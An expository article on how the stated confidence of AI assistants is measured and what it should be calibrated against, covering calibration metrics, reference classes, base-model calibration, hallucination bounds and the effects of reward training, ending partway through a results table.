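# What an AI assistant's stated confidence should be calibrated against

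## Calibration, and what a calibration claim leaves open

A set of probability statements is calibrated when the events they concern happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, for example when it rains on seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast. Much of the arithmetic comes from weather forecasting. Calibration matters for AI assistants because when an assistant says it is "80% sure" of an answer, the reader has to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or ignore it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one model's confidence matches its correctness. According to the same paper, the recent model releases it examined include results for dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but none for calibration.

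A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a longer string is the product of these token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "19" has probability 0.8 and "31" has probability 0.5 after "19", then "1931" has probability 0.4. Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in existing text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on web pages. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good replies and reward it for replies that score well.

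A stated confidence is the certainty that an assistant expresses in its reply, as a number or in a word such as "probably". The model produces it token by token, like the rest of the reply, rather than reading it from an internal gauge. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. This is plausible for a model trained only on human text, but it need not hold for every assistant, because developers can also train the stated numbers against outcomes.

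### How to measure calibration

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined the property in 1982 by an example: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 30%, 30% happen in the long run. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the same idea for classifiers, so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, where a "hit" means that the event in question happened:

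P(hit | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Nobody can check this exactly. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite test supplies few cases at any one of them. Researchers therefore sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of hits. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps and weights each bin by its size:

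ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |hitsₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, hitsₘ is the share of hits in the bin, and confₘ is its average confidence. For example, an assistant might make ten claims, five with 90% confidence, of which four are true, and five with 60% confidence, of which two are true. The gaps between confidence and the share of hits are 10 and 20 points, and each bin holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

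A forecaster who gives 60% to each of the same ten claims is perfectly calibrated. Six of the ten are true, so the single bin shows no gap and the ECE is 0. But these forecasts don't help anyone decide which claims to check, because the true and false claims get the same number. Dawid made this point about a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, the paper's term for how concentrated a forecast is on particular outcomes.

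The forecaster who always says 60% has no discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn true claim carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(conf_true > conf_false) + ½ × P(conf_true = conf_false)

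The imaginary assistant's six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the false claim has the higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. For the forecaster who always says 60%, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all the assistant's percentages were divided by ten, AUROC would stay at 0.71, even though claims stated at 9% would be true four times in five. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) points out that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores changes where a user should set the threshold for trusting an answer, but doesn't affect the choice between scoring methods. Binned calibration typically doesn't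 fully preserve the order, because it gives every case in a bin the same value, and it harmed the ranking of answers in the tests of *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026).

One number that registers both properties is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed at the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no events its common form is

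Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Brier himself summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. On that doubled scale the ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% each time, the best possible constant, would have scored 0.42.

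The table below shows the results for the ten imaginary claims. The middle row replaces the assistant's 90% and 60% with the observed frequencies, 80% and 40%.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as stated (90% or 60%) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| Assistant after correction (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

The miscalibrated assistant beats the perfectly calibrated constant. Correcting its numbers removes 0.025 from its Brier score, and that is the whole price of its miscalibration. (The correction uses the same ten claims that then serve to score it, which flatters it. On new claims the gain would probably be smaller.)

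The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds. Gneiting and Raftery write S(P, Q) for the expected reward of someone who reports P when her own judgement is Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make a reward of a penalty, is strictly proper. Suppose she believes that rain has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% brings an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% to 0.30. Had the rule used the plain difference instead of its square, the honest 70% would cost 0.42 and the dishonest 100% only 0.30, so the rule would pay her to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability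 given to whatever happened, is strictly proper as well. It is harsher at the extremes, since a flat 0% for something that then occurs costs an infinite amount.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) go further in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, arguing that calibration metrics should play no part in judging how good a system's probabilities are. They say a proper score already penalizes miscalibration, and a calibration metric is useful only to a developer who can still repair the system. This seems right for choosing between two systems, as the table above illustrates on a small scale. The argument is weaker for someone who has one assistant and takes its numbers at face value. The calibration gap shows that person whether "90%" is too high or too low, which a Brier score of 0.225 does not.

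Some disagreements about whether models are "calibrated" are only about what the word means. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for what the paragraphs above call discrimination, and notes that other work uses it for the match between stated and observed rates. Here the word always has the second meaning.

### Score, target event and reference class

The formula P(hit | confidence = p) = p leaves three things unspecified: the score that counts as the model's confidence, the target event that must occur for a case to be a hit, and the reference class, which is the set of cases over which one counts. "This model is well calibrated" has no definite meaning without all three. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds base models remarkably well calibrated, but limits this finding to one specific notion of calibration based on repeated sampling.

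A finding that a model is overconfident may depend on which score was used to measure its confidence. For example, a model may give the answer "Canberra" a token probability of 0.97 and then write that it is 80% sure. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation* compared scores computed from the model's output probabilities with confidence that the model put into words, and the computed scores did significantly better on both calibration and ranking. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, where models issue structured commands to other software, the choice mattered even among scores that are all valid probabilities. On the same pooled set of tasks, a score labelled AVG was largely overconfident and had the worst calibration, while one labelled MAX had the best.

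Most people would define the target event as a correct answer, but someone has to decide what "correct" means for a free-form reply. Researchers usually leave this to an automatic marker, such as a count of words shared with a reference answer or a second language model acting as judge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that choosing a favourable marker can often make a confidence method look substantially better, even one as crude as the length of the reply. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) checked markers against people, with four annotators for each of 450 samples. Language-model judges agreed best with the annotators, and most of the older markers based on word overlap or text similarity agreed poorly. These comparisons concern how well a method ranks answers, but the marker also determines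 how many answers count as correct in a calibration test, so a lenient marker can make an overconfident model look calibrated.

The kind of event that a stated confidence refers to can also vary. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which the model, before answering a question, states the probability that it will answer correctly. The tester then collects many answers from the model to that same question and counts the correct ones. If 60 of 100 are correct, the model should have stated 60%, even though any single answer is either right or wrong.

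When an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, states its confidence, the figure may refer to the success of one step or of the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration on steps does not imply calibration on whole runs. Suppose that two agents each state 90% confidence at every one of ten steps, that each step is right 90% of the time, and that a run succeeds only if all ten steps are right. Both agents are perfectly calibrated on steps. If the first agent's errors are independent, it succeeds in about 35% of its runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the second agent's errors all fall in the same tenth of its runs, it succeeds in 90% of them. As a forecast for the whole run, 90% is therefore correct for the second agent but far too high for the first.

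Calibration also depends on the reference class. Ferrer and Ramos note that a classifier can be calibrated with respect to one reference distribution and miscalibrated with respect to another, and that talk of "the true distribution" in the literature tends to obscure this. In an example from Dawid's paper, a forecaster says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Over the whole year the forecasts are calibrated. But rain comes in spells, so on days that follow a wet day the frequency might be 60%, and the same forecasts would be miscalibrated for those days.

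Measured calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. If a model states 80% confidence in every answer, and gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right, it will appear perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two but overconfident on a test of only hard questions. These figures are made up, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found this pattern in commercial models, which were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Lin and colleagues similarly report that averaging over all of an agent's runs can hide overconfidence that appears only at later stages.

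Cases can also be grouped by subject. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) takes answers with confidence between 90% and 100% and plots accuracy minus confidence separately for six subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, including nutrition, computer security and applied ethics. The paper lists the need for representative data as its most significant limitation, and adds that even one topic can behave differently across settings, such as chemistry in a trivia quiz and in a home project. Choosing the class for a single case is an old puzzle in philosophy, called the reference class problem.

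### The bridge

In an invented case, a user asks an assistant when a local bridge opened. The assistant replies that the bridge opened in 1931 and says it is 80% sure. Someone then collects five figures.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 55% | Comparable sentences on the web in which the year is 1931 |
| 90% | Repeated answers by the assistant that say 1931 (90 of 100) |
| 72% | True claims among all the benchmark claims that the assistant states at 80% |
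| 50% | True claims among those of them that concern local history |
| 95% | How sure readers of the reply are, on average, that the bridge opened in 1931 |

The assistant's 80% is 25 points too high when compared with the web sentences and 10 points too low when compared with its own repeated answers. The 72% and the 50% use the same score (the stated number) and the same target event (the claim being true). They differ only in the reference class, but the 72% suggests mild overconfidence, while the 50% suggests the claims are as likely to be false as true. If the developers made the assistant say 72% wherever it now says 80%, it would be calibrated at that level on the benchmark as a whole, but the local history claims it gave 72% would still be true only half the time.

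The 95% is the reader's confidence, not a frequency, and it can be checked against the truth just as the assistant's confidence can. An assistant whose claims made with 80% confidence came true exactly 80% of the time would still leave readers overconfident if they routinely took "80%" to mean "almost certainly".

The bridge itself doesn't settle the matter either. Finding its opening date in the town archive would show whether 1931 was the right answer, but not whether 80% was the right confidence to attach to it. Dawid warns against treating a forecast as an estimate of some "true" probability that belongs to the single case. Calibration avoids the need for such a probability by counting over many cases, but someone still has to decide which cases to include and what to count in them. It therefore remains open which of the five figures, if any, the 80% should have matched.

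## The probability of the next word in human text

One of the five figures about the bridge was the share of comparable web sentences that give 1931 as the year. Pretraining fits a base model's token probabilities to frequencies like this one. It scores the model on each token of existing text with the logarithmic penalty from the previous section, which machine-learning researchers usually call log loss or cross-entropy. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this is exactly maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

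### Why log loss favours calibration

Because log loss is strictly proper, a model would do best by giving each token its true frequency in that context. No real model manages this everywhere, but calibration requires much less. Suppose that in some set of contexts a model gives 70% to its favourite next token, and that this token follows in only 60% of them. The part of the average loss that depends on this probability is (with natural logarithms)

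0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

Now lower the 70% to 60% and raise every other token's probability by a third, so that the total is still 1:

0.6 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

This correction lowers the loss and requires no new knowledge about any of the contexts. It is a rule of the form "wherever the model would give 70%, give 60%". A large network can easily represent such a rule, so the model should already have learned it during training.

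Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider multiplying the probability of every string that the model rates above some threshold by a common factor s, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals, in size, the gap between the total probability the model gives these strings and their actual share of the text. If there is a gap, a slightly different s would lower the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. They add that a small gap at one threshold is a weaker property than a low ECE.

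Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, looked for such unused corrections in 45 publicly available models. They fitted each correction on half of a set of 96 recent web texts, scored it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. A simple correction to the probability of the top token reduced log loss by at most 0.044%, and for one model it slightly increased the loss. More flexible corrections, including a small neural network, reduced it by less than 0.34%. These gains are only a lower limit on the miscalibration, since an untried correction might gain more. Still, they are good evidence that little is left to gain from adjusting the probabilities alone.

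A language model can be calibrated even if its predictions carry almost no information, like those of the forecaster who always says 60%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language, whatever the context. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly generate gibberish.

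### From tokens to answers

Token probabilities are also hard to read as confidence in an answer. A model asked for the capital of France might give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each wording has its own probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains how calibration on tokens can still carry over to answers.

The paper's main device is a function B that sorts replies by meaning. It takes a question and a reply and returns a group label, so that all three replies about Paris get the same label. For a question x, the model's probability for group k is the sum over the replies in that group:

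π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all replies z with B(x, z) = k

Let k* be the most probable group and y the reference answer. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if

P(B(x, y) = k* | π(k* | x) = c) = c, for every c

Among questions where the most common answer takes 70% of the probability, that answer should match the reference 70% of the time. The score is answer agreement, the share of repeated replies that give the same answer in substance, and the target event is a match with the reference answer. The result depends on B, the way replies are grouped, so a model may be calibrated for one grouping and miscalibrated for another.

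The paper then links this property to the loss. Consider corrections that multiply the probability of every reply in the top group by a factor e^τ and then rescale all the replies' probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here τ may depend on the confidence c but on nothing else. If the top group is right in a share a of the questions at that confidence, the correction changes the average loss by

ln(1 − c + c × e^τ) − a × τ

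The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so leaving the model alone is best exactly when c = a. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best factor is about 0.64, which lowers the loss by 0.023, as in the token example. A model is "locally loss-optimal" for a family of corrections if none of them lowers its loss. The paper proves that, for any grouping function and any set of questions, a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for this family.

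The theorem doesn't establish whether a real model can learn such a correction. The correction applies to whole answers, while the model can only adjust one token at a time. Suppose the model opens its reply with "Paris" 40% of the time and with "It's" 60% of the time, and half of the replies that open with "It's" also give Paris as the answer. The model then answers Paris 70% of the time. To reduce that to 60%, the correction lowers the probability of opening with "Paris" from 40% to about 34%, raises the probability of opening with "It's" to about 66%, and lowers the probability of answering Paris after "It's" from 50% to about 39%. The model can adjust its first token correctly only if it can already predict how often a reply that starts with "It's" will give Paris as the answer.

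According to the paper, a base model should therefore be calibrated on answers if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This requires predicting only what it is likely to say, not which answer is right. The paper proves the equivalence, and it proves that a model with these predictions could represent the correction with little extra computation. It only conjectures that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement.

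### The experiments

The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K (school-level word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models) and TriviaQA. Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to reply in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers drew 50 replies, grouped them by meaning, and compared the size of the largest group with how often that group was right.

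| Model | Direct answers | Step-by-step reasoning (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The result for base models did not depend on size. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, although they got far fewer answers right. Small models gave their top answers lower probabilities, which roughly matched their lower accuracy.

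The paper also compares three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version that developers had trained further to imitate example replies, and a version that they had then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with a method called direct preference optimization. The preference-trained model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation training also uses log loss, while the preference objective is not a proper scoring rule. One lineage is thin evidence, but it suggests that the damage comes from the kind of objective and not from post-training as such. (How to read an assistant's token probabilities after such training is the subject of the next section.)

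Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition because, on a hard problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models are underconfident here because their confidence is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer. If 30 of 50 attempts reach 42 and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, the confidence is 60%. But when the most common answer is right on nearly every such problem, the accuracy is close to 100%.

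To test the condition itself, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. They used GSM8K and all three styles of reply. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both worst for step-by-step replies and for the smallest model answering in full sentences. The prediction test needs no answer key, so a developer could in principle use it to find where a base model's answer frequencies are likely to be calibrated.

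The theory may also explain why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the number of errors and often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise.

### Likely to be written and likely to be true

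The theory supports only the claim that a base model's probabilities are calibrated to the kind of text it trained on, although these experiments compared models with answer keys. In the theorem, the reference answer y is a continuation drawn from that kind of text, whether or not the text is right. Aboulalaâ stresses that the calibrated event is "this token comes next", not "this assertion is true", and that calibration on one implies nothing about calibration on the other.

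Whether the two agree in practice depends on why a model is unsure. The texts themselves may disagree, with 70% of them giving one answer and 30% another. Or the texts may all agree, while the model has not learned what they agree on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express this as a sum. For a calibrated model,

average uncertainty of the predictions = variation in the text itself + information in the context that the model fails to use

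The terms are entropies, which measure how spread out a distribution is. A token probability of 70% mixes the two, and the number alone doesn't show how much of each it contains.

The standards coincide when the uncertainty is all of the second kind and the texts are right. Among questions where the model gives 70% to its top answer, that answer then matches the texts, and so is true, 70% of the time. Much trivia and school mathematics is probably close to this. The questions must also resemble the training text. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* covers only questions from the distribution on which the model trained, but the paper suggests that pretraining text is so large and varied that models behave as if it had included the test sets.

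A model that reproduces the split of answers in human text can be underconfident even when most of the texts are correct. If, for each question in a field, 70% of texts give the right answer, the model will give that answer with 70% confidence and always be right.

The gap is much wider when most texts repeat an error. Suppose a base model gives 80% probability to its top answer on each of 1,000 questions. On 900 of them, the texts agree on the correct answer, and the model's top answer is right 720 times. The other 100 are questions such as when a bridge opened, where the correct year is 1932 but a popular guidebook misprinted it as 1931. On each of these, 80% of the texts copy the error and 20% give the correct answer, and the model gives the two answers those same probabilities.

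| Questions | Number | Top answer matches a randomly drawn text | Top answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts agree on the right answer | 900 | 720 (80%) | 720 (80%) |
| Most texts copy an error | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 720 (72%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated to the text in every row. It is 8 points overconfident overall when measured against the truth, and it is wrong every time on the copied errors.

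More training on the same text wouldn't fix this. With 80% on 1931 and 20% on 1932, the model's average log loss on texts about the misprinted bridge is 0.50. If it switched to 20% and 80%, its loss would rise to 1.33, because four out of five texts would still give 1931. On such questions, minimizing log loss moves the model away from the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that large training corpora often contain many factual errors, which base models may replicate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* makes an explicit exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on which it would be unsurprising for base models to be miscalibrated.

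Text and truth also part when the context is not a sincere statement by a well-informed writer. A novel may place a real battle in the wrong century, and a historian may quote a false claim in order to refute it. In both cases a good prediction of the next word follows the novel or the quotation. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) provides a simple way to formalize the role of the author. It treats each text z as the work of a writer with some set of beliefs w, so that the frequency of the text is an average over the writers who contribute to the corpus:

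p(z) = Σ p(w) × p(z | w), over all sets of beliefs w

The paper uses a separate symbol for the probability that z is true.

A prompt changes the prediction partly by changing which writers are likely. Suppose that 90% of writers are careful and get 95% of their facts right, while 10% are careless and get only 40% right. With no other clue, the probability that the next fact is right is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 90%. Now suppose that the prompt already contains two false statements. A careful writer makes two errors in a row with probability 0.05², and a careless one does so with probability 0.6². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is careless is then about 94%, and the probability that the next fact is right falls to about 43%. A base model that follows these frequencies is calibrated to the text in both cases, although neither its knowledge nor the truth of the fact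 in question has changed.

"What a person would write here" depends on the person and the occasion. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the Pythia family of base models with people who filled in the missing word of a sentence. The models gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three out of four people supplied. People who complete a sentence for an experiment probably choose the obvious word more often than people writing something of their own, so this gap doesn't show that the models are miscalibrated on web text.

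*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues in general against using token log-probabilities as probabilities about the world. That seems too strict for a base model on ordinary trivia, where answer frequencies matched the answer keys well. But the match depends on the quality of the text, which someone who sees only the probability can't check. Some researchers therefore propose training on truth instead of text.

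### Facts that appear only once

Even if every sentence in the training text were true, a base model that matched its frequencies would produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove this for "arbitrary facts", which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a post reporting that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Such posts are common, so a model that generates them as often as people write them will produce many. But most new posts report lunches that the training text never mentioned, and the model can't tell which of the many possible lunches took place, so it will mostly make them up.

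The amount of invention depends on how much future text will concern facts absent from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates this from the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. If one document is removed from the training set at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else equals that share, so the share indicates how often the next document will bring a new fact.

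In the simplest version of the theorem, each training document states at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the model writes without a prompt. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

share of invented facts ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7 / √n

where n is the number of training documents. Calibration here concerns facts instead of tokens: among the facts that the model generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text should equal that probability. For example, take a million posts about lunches, half of which report a lunch that appears only once, with a million false alternatives for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least 49% of the lunches it reports. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical follow-up, treats the last two terms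 as negligible at realistic data sizes.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. They describe a program that usually repeats facts from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random, at a rate equal to the share of facts seen once. With high probability, the program is almost perfectly calibrated and invents facts at no more than that rate. The number of facts seen once only indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The facts seen once are not the ones it gets wrong, since it could memorize them all.

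The original bound is weak when there are few false alternatives. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the bound subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82, which is too much for it to be useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues fixed this in 2025 by replacing that term with 2/364. They also extended the theorem to cover questions and training text that sometimes includes "I don't know" as an answer. Under their version, if a fifth of 100 million training examples state a birthday that occurs only once, a calibrated base model must err at least about 18% of the time.

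All these results assume that the unseen facts follow no pattern the model could exploit. One of the original assumptions is that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the error term grows with the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the bound rules nothing out.

The theorem has no such consequence for facts that the training text repeats or that follow from rules. Books and articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a base model to invent references, although models have done so. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The theorem also doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule.

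The theorem also does not show that an assistant must hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Because it never invents anything, the theorem implies that it must be badly miscalibrated as a predictor of text. This kind of miscalibration is desirable in an assistant. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday doesn't want a date merely because people who write about birthdays usually give one.

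The theorem also concerns how often a model produces a statement, not how confident the model says it is in that statement. Suppose an assistant with no information about someone's birthday says that its guess is 3 July and that the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The date is almost certainly wrong, but if the assistant answers all such questions this way and about one guess in 365 is correct, its stated confidence is calibrated to the truth.

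## What token probabilities mean after a model becomes an assistant

Post-training does not change the form of a model's output. If the model has only learned to imitate example replies, its token probabilities can reasonably be read as forecasts, like a base model's, although they now forecast what the writers of the examples would say.

Reward training aims instead for replies that score well. The model writes replies, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an automatic check of the final answer or from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements to predict which of two replies people prefer. Researchers call the version that uses human judgements reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

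### From a forecast to a policy

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, say the problem with a pure reward objective is that it treats the model as a policy instead of a generative model. A generative model should capture the full variety of the texts it imitates, whereas a policy should choose the best action. If only reward counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the reply, or tied replies, with the highest reward.

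Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, there is a 60% chance that a bridge opened in 1931 and a 40% chance that it opened in 1932. A calibrated forecaster gives the two years those probabilities. If it sampled its answers from this forecast, it would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time over many such questions. A policy that always gives the more likely year is right 60% of the time, so it gets more reward. Successful training therefore pushes the probability of "1931" towards 100%, although answers of this kind are still right only 60% of the time, and the reward does not penalize this mismatch.

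*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, without a term to preserve variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This seems too strong, since several wordings of the right answer may earn the same reward, and any split of probability among them would then be optimal. But in either version, the objective does not reward the model for keeping some probability on a second answer to reflect its uncertainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that rewarding only correctness encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain.

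RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak and colleagues derive the best policy under this penalty:

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the original model's probability for reply x, r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model originally gave 60% to 1931 and 40% to 1932, and the reward model scores 1931 one point higher. The new probability of 1931 is 80% if β is 1, 92% if β is 0.5, and 99% if β is 0.25. The developer chooses β, and the reward may depend on tone or length as well as truth. The 92% can therefore be the correct result of training without matching how often anything happens in the world.

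Korbak and colleagues view the formula more favourably. They read it as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and say the penalty preserves the variety of the model's output. But this evidence only shows that a reply is good by the reward's standard, which a false reply can meet.

A sharper distribution is therefore hard to interpret. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), entropy may fall during reward training because the model has dropped errors, redundant wording or valid alternative solutions. A rise in a token's probability from 70% to 95% doesn't show which of these has happened.

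### The early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters were well calibrated. The letters matter because each option is then a single token, so probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

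For open questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" introduced P(True). The model first proposes an answer. A new prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and ends just before the letter. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to A. It is still a token probability, but the token is now a judgment of the proposed answer, so the target event is that the answer is true. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. Showing the model five of its own attempts also helped it judge one of them, mainly when the answers were short.

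Kadavath and colleagues also briefly checked a model after RLHF. Its letter probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling largely corrected them on three different tests. This method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2.5, the value they used, a split of 95% to 5% becomes about 76% to 24%. Since the same T worked on all three tests, RLHF had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without doing much other damage to calibration. The researchers warned that more intensive reward training might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling could not fix.

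A year later, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plotted GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training, again using the probabilities of the letters A to D. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training hurt its calibration significantly.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then tested whether users of such assistants should rely on stated confidence instead. GPT-4's stated numbers had a lower ECE than its "conditional probabilities" on all three sets of questions: 0.024 against 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 against 0.219 on the science questions of SciQ, and 0.350 against 0.445 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the ECE of its stated numbers on SciQ to 0.056. Claude 1, however, did worse on SciQ with a single stated number than with its conditional probability.

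In this paper, Tian and colleagues compared most of the assistants' stated confidence with answer agreement rather than token probabilities, because many of the companies did not reveal those probabilities. They drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. They also plotted token probabilities for Llama-2-70B, an open model, and found that RLHF generally made them worse calibrated.

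### Training or chat format?

In all these tests, the chat format alone might make an assistant look miscalibrated. Assistants normally receive input with special markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, while base models receive plain text. To separate the effect of the format from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave MMLU questions to each base model, to its post-trained version in plain text, and to the post-trained version in the chat format. The table shows averages over the six models.

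| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

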